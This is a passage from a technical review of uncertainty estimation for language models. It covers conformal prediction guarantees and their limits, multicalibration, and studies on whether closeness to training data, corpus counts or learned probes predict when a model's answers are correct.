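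Users would prefer a guarantee for each input x, known as conditional coverage:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here Y is the right answer and C(X) is the set. Statisticians had already proved that no useful method can provide this guarantee for every distribution when inputs vary continuously. For numerical predictions, the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average at almost every input.

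The proof relies on exceptions that a finite sample can't rule out. Suppose a method gives small sets of answers for questions about drug doses. For one particular question outside the calibration set, the right answer might be completely different from the pattern in the data. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every question under every distribution must allow for any such answer to any such question, so it has to include every possible answer at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that this holds even when the real distribution is smooth and simple, because the method can't confirm that from the data.

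Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, considered a weaker guarantee that requires coverage only for groups that make up at least a fraction δ of all inputs, such as 10%. A method can trivially achieve 90% coverage in every such group by having 99% coverage overall, because even if every failure falls within one group that makes up 10% of inputs, coverage in that group is still 90%. But 99% coverage usually requires much larger sets than 90% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, no method that meets the weaker guarantee for all such groups and all distributions can produce shorter intervals on average than this trivial approach or a randomised version of it.

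Text is discrete, with only finitely many questions of a given length, so a method can guarantee coverage for each distinct question by using only calibration examples of that exact question. This is little help in practice, because for any question without calibration examples, the method returns a set containing every possible answer.

Confidence scores face a similar limit. Suppose a model answers 1,000 different questions once each and gets half of them right. Each answer may have had a 50% chance of being right, or half may have been certain to be right and the rest certain to be wrong. If we know nothing about how the questions are related, the results look the same in both cases. A distribution-free interval for the chance that a particular answer is right must therefore stay wide, however many questions the developer grades. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*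 (2025) lists several impossibility results of this kind for conditional means, which include the probability that a particular answer is correct.

Under these theorems, no informative guarantee can hold for every input without assumptions. They do not show that a given score is inaccurate on individual questions, and guarantees that cover fewer groups or assume more about the data are still possible.

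### Guarantees for chosen groups

Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within each of a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. For every score v and every group G in the collection,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = v,\; x \in G) = v$$

Gopalan and Hu motivate this with a model of disease risk that is calibrated for the whole population but not for patients with a certain medical history. If these patients are a small fraction of the data, the problem barely affects the overall calibration error.

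A developer can approach multicalibration by repeatedly correcting the scores. If scores in some band are too high by an average of g for one group, lowering them by g reduces the average squared error there by g². The squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, leaving only small gaps.

The groups could be bands of distance from the training data. Multicalibration would then rule out scores that are too low for familiar questions and too high for unfamiliar ones, as in the earlier example of temperature scaling. Used this way, a similarity signal gives a learned score a guarantee that holds separately for familiar and unfamiliar questions, which overall calibration can't provide.

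Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an equivalent for conformal prediction that divides inputs into fixed groups and computes a separate threshold for each. If the groups are familiar and unfamiliar questions, coverage is at least 90% in both, instead of 97% in one and 27% in the other. Schmaltz's assurance is also a guarantee for groups, because it applies to each true label within a region.

More groups require more labels. Five distance bands and ten score bands make 50 groups, so 5,000 graded answers would leave an average of 100 in each, with a margin of 0.14. For conformal prediction at 90%, a group with fewer than nine calibration examples gets sets that contain every option. The outermost distance band is a particular problem because it has no outer limit. A new question in that band may be much farther from the training data than any of the band's graded examples.

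A more natural requirement is coverage among the questions most similar to the new one, wherever it lies. Barber and colleagues also considered this, requiring coverage within every ball (all inputs within some distance of a centre) that contains at least a fraction δ of inputs. In high dimensions, balls can pick out almost any subset of a small sample, so this requirement is nearly as strong as covering all groups. For a guarantee that holds for all exchangeable data, the trivial approach is again the best possible if the number of dimensions is at least 2n + 1, where n is the number of examples. Hidden states of 4,096 numbers meet this condition for up to 2,047 examples.

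A simpler family of groups avoids this problem. If closeness is a single number, such as the distance to the nearest reference example, each group can be a range of values. Barber and colleagues showed that a modified form of conformal prediction can then produce intervals close to the best of their type, if there are enough examples for the size of the groups.

### What a distance threshold guarantees

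A similarity signal can have a guarantee without any graded answers. Suppose a developer computes the distance from each of 99 held-out familiar questions to the reference set, then flags a new question as unfamiliar if its distance exceeds the 95th smallest of these. The rank argument applies again, so a new familiar question that is exchangeable with the held-out ones has at most a 5% chance of being flagged. This works for any distance, including Mahalanobis distance when the data aren't Gaussian, as long as the held-out questions weren't used to build the reference set or fit the distance.

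The 5% limit applies to the share of familiar questions that are flagged, so many of the flagged questions can still be false alarms. If 9,900 of 10,000 questions are familiar, the system will flag about 495 of them. Even if it also flags all 100 unfamiliar questions, only about one in six flagged questions will be unfamiliar. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged items by using the whole batch to set a stricter threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds when all the comparisons use the same held-out examples, provided that the data are independent. In this example, limiting the share to 10% would require a threshold that only about one in 1,000 familiar questions exceeds, so the developer would need roughly 1,000 held-out examples.

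The rank argument does not ensure that the system detects unfamiliar questions. A program that ignored the questions and flagged one in 20 at random would also have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and it would miss 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Detection depends on whether unfamiliar questions lie further from the training data than familiar ones, and a developer can test this only on the kinds of unfamiliar question that someone thought to collect. The false-alarm rate also does not measure whether the model answers familiar questions correctly.

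### Inferring accuracy from neighbours

Closeness can support a claim about correctness if accuracy changes gradually from one question to the next. Let a(x) be the probability that the model answers question x correctly, and let d be the distance between two questions. The usual way to express gradual change is a Lipschitz condition:

$$|a(x) - a(x')| \le L\,d(x, x')$$

The constant L limits how much accuracy can change per unit of distance. Suppose the developer has graded answers to the k nearest questions, with yᵢ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the outcomes are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

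$$a(x) \ge \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i - \frac{L}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2k}}$$

The first term is the accuracy on the neighbours, the second allows for their distance and the third for sampling error. Suppose the model got 90 of 100 neighbours right, their average distance is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. If L is 1, the new answer has at least a 68% chance of being right. If L is 5, the bound drops to 28%, and if L is 10, it is useless because it falls below zero. Using more neighbours reduces the sampling error but brings in questions that are farther away.

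For text embeddings, nobody knows L. Questions about "the dose for adults" and "the dose for infants" may lie only 0.05 apart. If the model's accuracy is 95% on one and 20% on the other, L must be at least 0.75/0.05, or 15, which makes the bound useless for most questions. Testing more pairs can reveal a larger L but can't show that L is small, because an untested pair might differ more sharply. The same obstacle prevents a guarantee for every input.

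The constraint that Liu and colleagues placed on their network doesn't solve this, because it only limits how far hidden states can move when an input changes. The bound requires a limit on how much the probability of a correct answer can change. For example, the hidden states for two dose questions can be suitably far apart even if the model has learned only one of the doses.

Learned scores need a similar assumption to support claims about individual questions. Barber and colleagues note that methods can achieve conditional coverage as the amount of data grows without limit, if the distribution is smooth enough. A logistic regression on hidden states needs the more specific assumption that accuracy follows a particular curve. With either approach, the developer can check the assumption on graded questions but can't prove that it holds for the next one.

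### Weighting calibration examples by closeness

Conformal prediction can also use closeness by giving more weight to some calibration examples than to others. The strongest guarantee applies when the mix of questions changes but the relationship between questions and right answers stays the same. Suppose 10% of calibration questions are unfamiliar, but 50% of the questions in use are. Each unfamiliar example should get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each familiar one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a threshold based on the correct weights restores 90% coverage under the new mix. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights. If the new questions include a kind that is absent from the calibration set, no weights can restore the guarantee.

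Another approach weights the calibration examples separately for each new question, according to how close they are to it, so that the threshold reflects the model's errors on similar questions. This weighting alone does not guarantee average coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a correction that restores the average guarantee. They also describe a randomised version that guarantees coverage for inputs concentrated around a random point near the new question, but neither method guarantees coverage for the new question itself.

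Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, applied closeness weighting to text generation, where the set contains possible next tokens. They stored the model's hidden states for calibration texts, along with a score for how far down the model's ranking the right token was. At each step, their method finds the 100 nearest stored states and weights each one by its distance from the current state z:

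$$w_i = \exp\left(-\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2 / \tau\right)$$

The number τ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The method then computes a weighted threshold and samples the next token from the resulting set. The theory behind it gives a weaker form of the usual guarantee:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_i \tilde{w}_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \tilde{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + \sum_j w_j}$$

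Here εᵢ measures how much the distribution of calibration example i differs from that of the new input, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate this penalty. The original proof also assumes fixed weights, but their method's weights depend on the data, so the bound is only a guide to how the method should behave.

Their experiments used translation and text-generation models with 350 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 90% coverage target. In translation, coverage ranged from 83% to 91%, with sets that averaged 16% to 38% of the vocabulary. An existing conformal method covered more than 99% of the correct tokens, but only by including 94% or more of the vocabulary. In text generation, the weighted method slightly exceeded the target. Nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a fixed total probability,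 covered 89% there with much smaller sets. But when the researchers grouped the larger model's sets by size, nucleus sampling had 0% coverage in its worst group, compared with at least 83% for the weighted method.

One experiment simulated a distribution shift by adding random noise to the models' internal vectors. In text generation, the weighted method's token sets grew with the noise and their coverage stayed close to the target, while the coverage of nucleus sampling fell. This suggests that nearby examples help under shift, although artificial noise may not resemble a real change of topic. Next-token coverage also doesn't measure the accuracy of a whole answer, since a false sentence can consist entirely of plausible tokens.

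The method's behaviour without nearby examples depends on τ. If τ is small, distant examples get very little weight. With 100 neighbours that each have a weight of 0.05, the normalised weights add up to 5/6, or 83%. This is less than 90%, so there is no finite threshold and the set has to include the whole vocabulary, which is safe but useless. If τ is large, the same neighbours might each have a weight of 0.5. Their normalised weights add up to 98%, and the method can produce a small set. But if each ε is 0.3, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 61%, and the user gets no warning because they can't measure ε.

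## Does closeness to training data predict a correct answer?

A distance threshold can limit false alarms without measuring whether the model's answers are right, so researchers need experiments to find out whether models are more accurate near their training data. Theory also gives a clear prediction for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the fact that a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. They then estimate how often a model will face a question like this:

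1. Anyone can turn a language model into a true-or-false classifier by accepting every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. On an even mix of true statements and random false ones, the model's own error rate is at least about twice the classifier's.
2. If a birthday is absent from the training data, the classifier can do no better than a coin toss. Suppose 20% of questions concern such birthdays. The classifier then gets about 10% of the mix wrong, so the model answers about 20% of questions wrongly.
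3. Nobody can directly count what a corpus leaves out, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates it. The chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once.

If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the pretraining corpus, a base model (one without post-training) should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. This 20% is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If a corpus has 1,000 birthday statements and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once, the rate is 20%, however many people the other 800 cover.

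The full theorem includes some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For a question about someone's birthday, |E| is 364. If sr is 0.2 and δ is zero, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The simple 20% figure is therefore accurate only for very large datasets.

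The theorem uses the number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data to indicate how many never appear. It does not predict that a model will get a fact wrong because the fact appeared only once. A model that memorised every birthday in its training data and guessed the rest would also have an error rate of about 20%, and all its errors would be on people whose birthdays it had never seen.

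Kalai and colleagues assume that the facts are random and independent, that each has one wording, that the training data contain no errors, and that questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. They expect more errors when the data are noisy or a fact has several wordings. The bound also requires δ to be small. Pretraining usually ensures this, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training can change δ, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The bound therefore doesn't directly apply to the chatbots most people use.

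This argument only partly supports using similarity to training data as a signal of correctness. It implies that a fact missing from the training data leads to errors, but a question about that fact can still resemble the training data. A corpus with a million birthdays contains a lot of text like "When was Mia Holdner born?", even if it never mentions her.

### Counting documents that contain the fact

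Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested whether models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in the pretraining data. For each trivia question, they counted the pretraining documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the right answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they would count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000.

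Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. The comparison is imperfect because the people could read the relevant text. A stronger test compared two versions of a 4.8-billion-parameter model, the second trained without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but hardly changed it on questions that had few, because the first model had done badly on those too. This is good evidence that the documents themselves improve accuracy.

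Kandpal and colleagues' count can explain errors, but it can't serve directly as a confidence score because it requires the right answer. A system in use can only count the answer the model gives, as Min and colleagues' co-occurrence check does. Counting only the question entity or only the answer entity is not an adequate substitute. Among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times, neither count correlated with accuracy.

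*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) confirms the trend in nanochat, a family of small models with a public training corpus. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers were found in more than 50 documents as on those whose answers were found in one to five, except in the smallest models, which could answer almost nothing. On questions from Google searches, a 1.9-billion-parameter model was right about 20% of the time if the corpus contained the answer and 0.8% of the time if it didn't. Finding the answer in the corpus was therefore little reason to trust the model's response, although not finding it almost always meant the response was wrong. The corpus contained answers to about two thirds of the questions, and these questions accounted for about 61% of the model's errors.

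Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested larger models from the OLMo 2 family on multiple-choice questions, where guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time:

| Model size | Frequent entities | Entities seen once | Events after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 87% | 54% | 33–34% |
| 13 billion | 88% | 61% | 36–38% |
| 32 billion | 92% | 68% | 44% |

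The last column exaggerates the effect of missing data because Ye and colleagues removed every question that any of the three models got right in 11 open-ended attempts. They did this to make sure the facts were new to the models, but it left only questions that the models find difficult. A gap remained without this filter, though its size varied.

Entity frequency can be a weak confidence score even when a model is much more accurate on frequent entities than on rare ones. Suppose half of the questions concern frequent entities and half concern entities seen once. With the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracies, a score that perfectly separated these groups would have an AUROC of only about 0.70, because the model gets many rare facts right and some common ones wrong, and the score can't rank answers within a group. Real questions also include many entities of moderate frequency, which should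 make it harder to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

Exposure also predicted how well a model could check its own answers. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether its answers were right 80% to 84% of the time on facts from its training data, but only 53% to 55% of the time on later events. Developers might therefore use corpus counts to decide when to trust a model's self-checks, although Ye and colleagues did not account for the different proportions of right and wrong answers in the two groups.

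Ye and colleagues counted exact strings, and *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that such counts are a lower limit on exposure. An exact search misses a sentence reprinted with a curly quotation mark, and the public index for OLMo 2 omits the last stage of pretraining. Some entities "seen once" may also have appeared more often under other names.

The name used in a question also affects whether a model can use what it has learned. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions with different names for the same person or thing. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Small spelling changes usually did less harm than aliases or abbreviations.

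In every model with a public corpus, accuracy rose with the frequency of both the entity and the particular name. After Nishida and colleagues controlled for the name's frequency, the correlation between the entity's frequency and accuracy was only 0.06 to 0.20. That correlation understates the total effect of exposure because the two frequencies tend to rise together, but it suggests that counting only the entity will miss many errors. Counting only the name is also inadequate, because it misses knowledge that the model gained under another name.

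### Phrase counts as a detector of errors

*Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* tested whether phrase counts that can be computed without knowing the right answer predict correctness. The researchers used RedPajama models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and counted phrases in 1.3 trillion tokens of training text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the frequency of the question's phrases predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.6 on open-domain questions, which come with no supporting passage. When a supplied passage contained the answer, the frequency of the question's phrases had no measurable relationship with correctness. The average log-probability of the model's answer was a better predictor on every dataset.

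The researchers trained classifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong answers to test whether counts help predict correctness beyond log-probability alone. On TriviaQA, adding counts raised a neural network's accuracy only from 0.776 to 0.781, well within the variation between runs. On NQ-Open, which consists of questions from Google searches, it raised a shallow decision tree's accuracy from 0.588 to 0.727.

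Several problems make the larger gain less convincing. A single threshold on log-probability already achieved an accuracy of 0.642 on NQ-Open, so the tree without counts was a poor baseline. The tree with counts also received the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not explain the whole improvement. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.076 and 0.057 for the two trees and 0.126 for the threshold. Each of the five runs may have had only 33 test answers, since all the NQ-Open accuracies in this comparison are multiples of 1/165.

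Some of the errors the counts caught were also trivial. One tree isolated a group of 57 wrong outputs, and the examples from that group consisted only of "Q:", which the model had copied from the prompt's format. A developer could catch these with a one-line rule.

Answers that were very frequent in the training data were often wrong, because many were memorised or template-like strings such as "Q:". Among less frequent answers, many of which were genuine names, higher counts went with greater accuracy. A score that rose with answer frequency would therefore give high confidence to some of the worst outputs. The count also includes every appearance of a string, not just those alongside the subject of the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes that a strong association in the corpus can make a false answer more probable than the true one, especially when the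 true fact is rare.

A count of zero can also be misleading. Of the five-token phrases in the NQ-Open questions, 44% never appear in the 1.3 trillion tokens, and some of these are ordinary wording. So a missing phrase is much weaker evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge than a missing fact.

### Density among similar texts

Embeddings don't depend on exact wording. *LMD3* first tested them in a controlled experiment with Llama 2 7B. The researchers took 1,000 of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and made three paraphrases of each. They fine-tuned versions of the model on ordinary training questions mixed with different numbers of these paraphrases, with or without an exact copy of each original question.

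The added questions raised both the kernel density around the test questions and the model's accuracy on them. Density reliably predicted accuracy (p < 0.001), even though it was calculated without the right answers or the model's outputs. Exact copies had a larger effect than paraphrases alone. Density can therefore be used to detect relevant training data when that data includes deliberately added near-copies of the test questions.

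The effect was much weaker in a natural pretraining corpus. The researchers divided Pythia 6.9B's corpus into about 3.5 billion short segments and compared density with the model's perplexity. On random segments from the corpus, perplexity fell as density among the 1,000 nearest neighbours rose. When the researchers measured density from random examples instead, perplexity tended to rise slightly with density. They suggest that a text close to many random examples may not be especially close to any particular text.

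A developer who computes density for the whole corpus could easily miss the useful part of this signal, because the 1,000 neighbours make up about 3 in 10 million of the segments and the random examples outweigh them in the estimate. For MMLU questions, overall density had no reliable relationship with the question's perplexity (p = 0.95), although the right answer's perplexity fell slightly as density rose. None of the pretraining tests measured accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about confidence.

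Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) compared similarity with accuracy in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*. They translated one classification task into several languages, which changed only its similarity to Pythia's mostly English training corpus. Pythia did best in English, which was closest to that corpus, and its accuracy generally fell gradually as they translated more of each text.

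Across different tasks, one study found no reliable relationship between a model's score and the task's similarity to the pretraining data. It compared models' scores on a varied set of multiple-choice tasks with six measures of similarity, including word distributions, embeddings and perplexity. None of the correlations was significant after a correction for the number of tests. The strongest, −0.67, was between the difference in word-pair distributions and the score of Flan-T5, the best of the three models. It was in the expected direction, with lower scores on tasks that differed more from the pretraining data. Within individual tasks, the questions that Pythia got right were no closer to the nearest pretraining document than those it got wrong. For a model fine-tuned on language-understanding tasks, closeness to the fine-tuning examples was not related to correct answers either.

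Yauney and colleagues also found that the measures of similarity did not significantly correlate with one another, so a task may count as familiar by one measure but not by another. They acknowledge that they have not disproved the link with accuracy. The tasks may all have been so close to these huge corpora that the differences in similarity were too small to matter. The models also had at most about 7 billion parameters.

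These results are compatible with those of Kandpal and colleagues, because Kandpal and colleagues counted documents likely to contain a particular fact, while Yauney and colleagues measured resemblance in wording or subject. For example, the document most similar to a question about Dante's birthplace might discuss his poetry and never mention Florence.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) trained models from scratch on different corpora and tested them on the same tasks. On easy science questions, a 3.36-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% after training on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and 70.2% after training on a general web collection whose words matched the test less closely. This comparison could help a developer choose a corpus, but it doesn't show a user which of a single model's answers to trust.

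### Near-copies and general skills

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned the open model Olmo 3 on "semantic duplicates", which pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. This raised accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, by about 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the closest non-duplicate texts in the corpus barely changed accuracy.

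However, even the closest texts had a cosine similarity to the puzzles of at most about 0.4, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from closer material on the same topic. For programming problems, where the corpus contained close matches, 60% to 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. At that level, embedding similarity is a fairly good sign that the model has trained on the same problem. Phrase matching is a much worse sign, since none of the standard methods Spiesberger and colleagues tried found more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

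When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on near-copies of only half of the MuSR puzzles, accuracy rose equally on the other half. A score based on distance to the nearest duplicate would have wrongly rated the model's answers on the first half as more reliable. But with exact copies of programming problems, accuracy rose by 17 points on the copied problems and 9 on the others, so distance would have helped somewhat to predict correct answers.

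Ye and colleagues found that difficulty mattered more than exposure in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, their 32-billion-parameter model solved 90% of grade-school problems from its training data and 88% of unseen problems from the same collection, but only 72% of a different set of problems it had seen in training. A score based on exposure would have wrongly ranked this last set above the unseen problems.

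Yauney and colleagues found that Pythia could often tell which of two online forums a post came from, but did no better than chance at telling whether the author had posted before or after noon. The text in the two tasks was almost equally similar to the pretraining corpus.

Density is therefore most informative about rare facts, provided that it measures support for the fact itself, and about questions with near-copies in the training data. Distance is less informative for general tasks, because a model may have been trained on similar text without learning to solve the problem, or may solve an unfamiliar problem with a method it learned elsewhere. Most of this evidence also comes from public-corpus models that are much smaller than today's leading models. The leading models can recall many more rare facts, so the number of documents needed for reliable answers about a fact is likely to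 differ.

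## Does learned confidence hold far from the data it was trained on?

Learned scores can also fail on questions unlike those whose graded answers developers used to fit the score. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested this by training models to predict their own accuracy and then trying them on questions at different distances from the training set.

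### Training models to predict their own accuracy

The study used ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Its multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medical exams) and a set of arithmetic problems that the researchers generated. The academic and arithmetic questions each came in versions with 4 and 10 options, which made five datasets.

The researchers split each dataset by topic and used about 90% of the questions for training. In medicine, for example, they trained on surgery, pharmacology and 16 other categories and tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, they tested on multiplication by a one-digit number. The arithmetic training set included harder multiplications and one-digit additions and subtractions, so the test questions were much closer to their training data than the medical ones were to theirs.

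Yax and colleagues added small trainable matrices to each model (a technique called LoRA) and a linear probe at the end of the network. The adapted model read the question and its options and predicted how accurate the original model would be, before any answer existed. Accuracy here means the probability that the original model gives to the right option. They also measured output consistency from the same probabilities:

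$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j$$

M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all the probability on one option.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of this gain may come from using a probe instead of stated percentages, rather than from the training.

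The predictions sometimes followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the unseen medical topics, they had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model nearly always chose a wrong option, and they never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, they correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

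The researchers compared datasets by subtracting confidence's correlation with consistency from its correlation with accuracy. A positive difference means that confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical questions | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical questions | All five datasets | −0.13 |

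Confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency only when both the training and test questions were arithmetic. When models trained on the other subjects were tested on arithmetic, their confidence still followed consistency more closely, so arithmetic questions don't simply make accuracy easier to predict.

### When a model is consistently wrong

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 95% to one wrong option on a four-option question and divides the other 5% equally among the remaining three. Its accuracy on the question is about 0.02, but its consistency is 0.82. A score that follows accuracy would be low enough for the user to ignore the answer, while one that follows consistency would make the answer look fairly safe. Asking again would not help much, because the model would give the same wrong answer about 19 times in 20.

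If the model instead gives 95% to the right option, its consistency is again 0.82, so a score that depends only on consistency can't distinguish the two cases. The score can still look well calibrated. Suppose the model gives 95% to the right option on 85 of 100 such questions and to a wrong option on the other 15. Its average accuracy is then 0.81, almost equal to the score. On a new subject where the model gives 95% to a wrong option on half of the questions, average accuracy drops to 0.48 and the score stays at 0.82.

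### How much depends on distance

Yax and colleagues also measured the average cosine distance from each of the 38,581 test questions to the 100 nearest questions in each training set. They then compared how far the predicted confidence was from accuracy and from consistency, after averaging over all the models and training runs. Confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency as the distance to the training questions grew, with a correlation of 0.49.

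The number of questions makes this trend look like stronger evidence than it is. Of those questions, 24,000 are the same 12,000 multiplication problems, each asked once with 4 answer options and once with 10. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence largely stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. Most of the original trend therefore probably reflects the difference between arithmetic and everything else, and it does not establish that confidence gets steadily worse as, say, medical questions become less familiar.

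The arithmetic result could also have arisen because the adapted model learned to work out which option was right. It saw the options and trained on 108,000 arithmetic questions. That skill would help it predict the original model's accuracy on similar multiplications, but it is different from knowing how reliable the original model is.

The finding about consistency is more secure, since it held with the probe in either position. Yax and colleagues suggest this is because a model has no direct access to the truth. Its training text contains errors, so it may be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, and both can produce the same internal signal. Consistency is available on any question, but accuracy on a topic has to be learned from examples of that topic.

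The course of training fits this account. Early in training, confidence followed consistency. With more training on the academic and medical questions, confidence came to match accuracy almost perfectly on those questions, but never on the test topics. The researchers compare this ability to predict accuracy on familiar kinds of questions to that of an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar ones. They suggest that errors made with high consistency may be undetectable from inside the model, though a failure to learn to detect them from three sources of questions doesn't show that it is impossible.

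The experiment tested only small models, with weights stored at reduced precision (4 bits), on multiple-choice questions that they answered without written reasoning. All the distances came from one embedding model. A larger model that checks its work in writing might catch some errors that these models could not.

The trained scores were still useful on distant topics, with a correlation of 0.81 on unseen medical topics. There, they mainly give the developer an estimate of consistency without repeated sampling.

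### Moving a threshold to another dataset

People who use a score for selective prediction also need its threshold to work on questions other than those used to set it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested this for 19 scores in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*. They used 500 graded answers to find the threshold that would catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then applied it to 1,000 other questions. If the target was 80% and the threshold caught 60%, the error was 0.20. They averaged this error over all targets from 0% to 100%. The worst possible average is 0.5, which a score would get if its thresholds caught no wrong answers at any target.

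These are the errors on trivia questions (TriviaQA) when the threshold came from other trivia questions in the same dataset, followed by the errors when it came from grade-school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Score | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| LARS, learned from words and their probabilities | 0.035, 0.130 | 0.048, 0.289 |
| SAPLMA, learned from hidden states | 0.046, 0.142 | Not tested |
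| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.030, 0.103 | 0.055, 0.049 |
| Semantic entropy, from the spread of meanings in repeated answers | 0.035, 0.073 | 0.060, 0.045 |
| P(True) | 0.035, 0.255 | 0.123, 0.200 |

When a threshold set on trivia was applied to mathematics, the error for LARS on GPT-4o-mini reached 0.395. But on Llama, P(True), which uses no labels, did worse than either learned score. Semantic entropy was among the few scores that stayed fairly accurate in every test.

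SAPLMA was trained on both trivia and mathematics, so only its threshold had not been fitted to the kind of question being tested. The problem occurred despite this broad training. With a threshold set on Natural Questions, a different set of factual questions that SAPLMA had not been trained on, its error on trivia was only 0.029. A threshold seems to transfer well between similar tasks, even if the datasets differ.

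### Learning from agreement instead of grades

If consistency is the signal that transfers, a developer could train a score to predict it directly and save the cost of grading. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, did this for nine models that write out their reasoning. Their method, BASC, works as follows:

1. The model answers each unlabelled question twice, and the developer records only whether the two answers agree.
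2. On half of the questions, a logistic regression learns to predict agreement from the model's hidden state.
3. On the other half, isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, adjusts the predictions to match the observed rate of agreement.

In use, the model answers each question once. Two answers to the same question are too few to measure well how consistently the model answers it, but pooling pairs from many questions gives the average consistency at each score.

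BASC has a distribution-free guarantee that its calibration error shrinks as the number of calibration questions grows. The guarantee concerns agreement, however. For correctness, the researchers derive

$$\text{CE}_{\text{correct}} \le \text{CE}_{\text{agree}} + \Delta$$

Here CE is the calibration error and Δ is the average gap, at each score, between the rate of agreement and the rate of correct answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, that answer has an agreement rate of 0.95 but is never correct. The guarantee covers only CE, and it holds only if later questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. Under a distribution shift, answers with the same score may agree more or less often than before, so the guarantee no longer holds.

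Zollo and colleagues tested the method on shifts between groups of languages, between two mathematics datasets and among three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average ECE against correctness:

| Test | Token probability | BASC, same source | BASC, shifted | Agreement with 100 further answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 0.135 | Not reported separately | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Mathematics | 0.101 | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
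| Factual questions | 0.290 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

BASC still worked fairly well across languages and factual questions. In mathematics its error doubled, making it almost no better than token probability. A simpler version, which skips step 2 and only adjusts token probabilities, had an ECE of 0.140 on mathematics, worse than making no adjustment.

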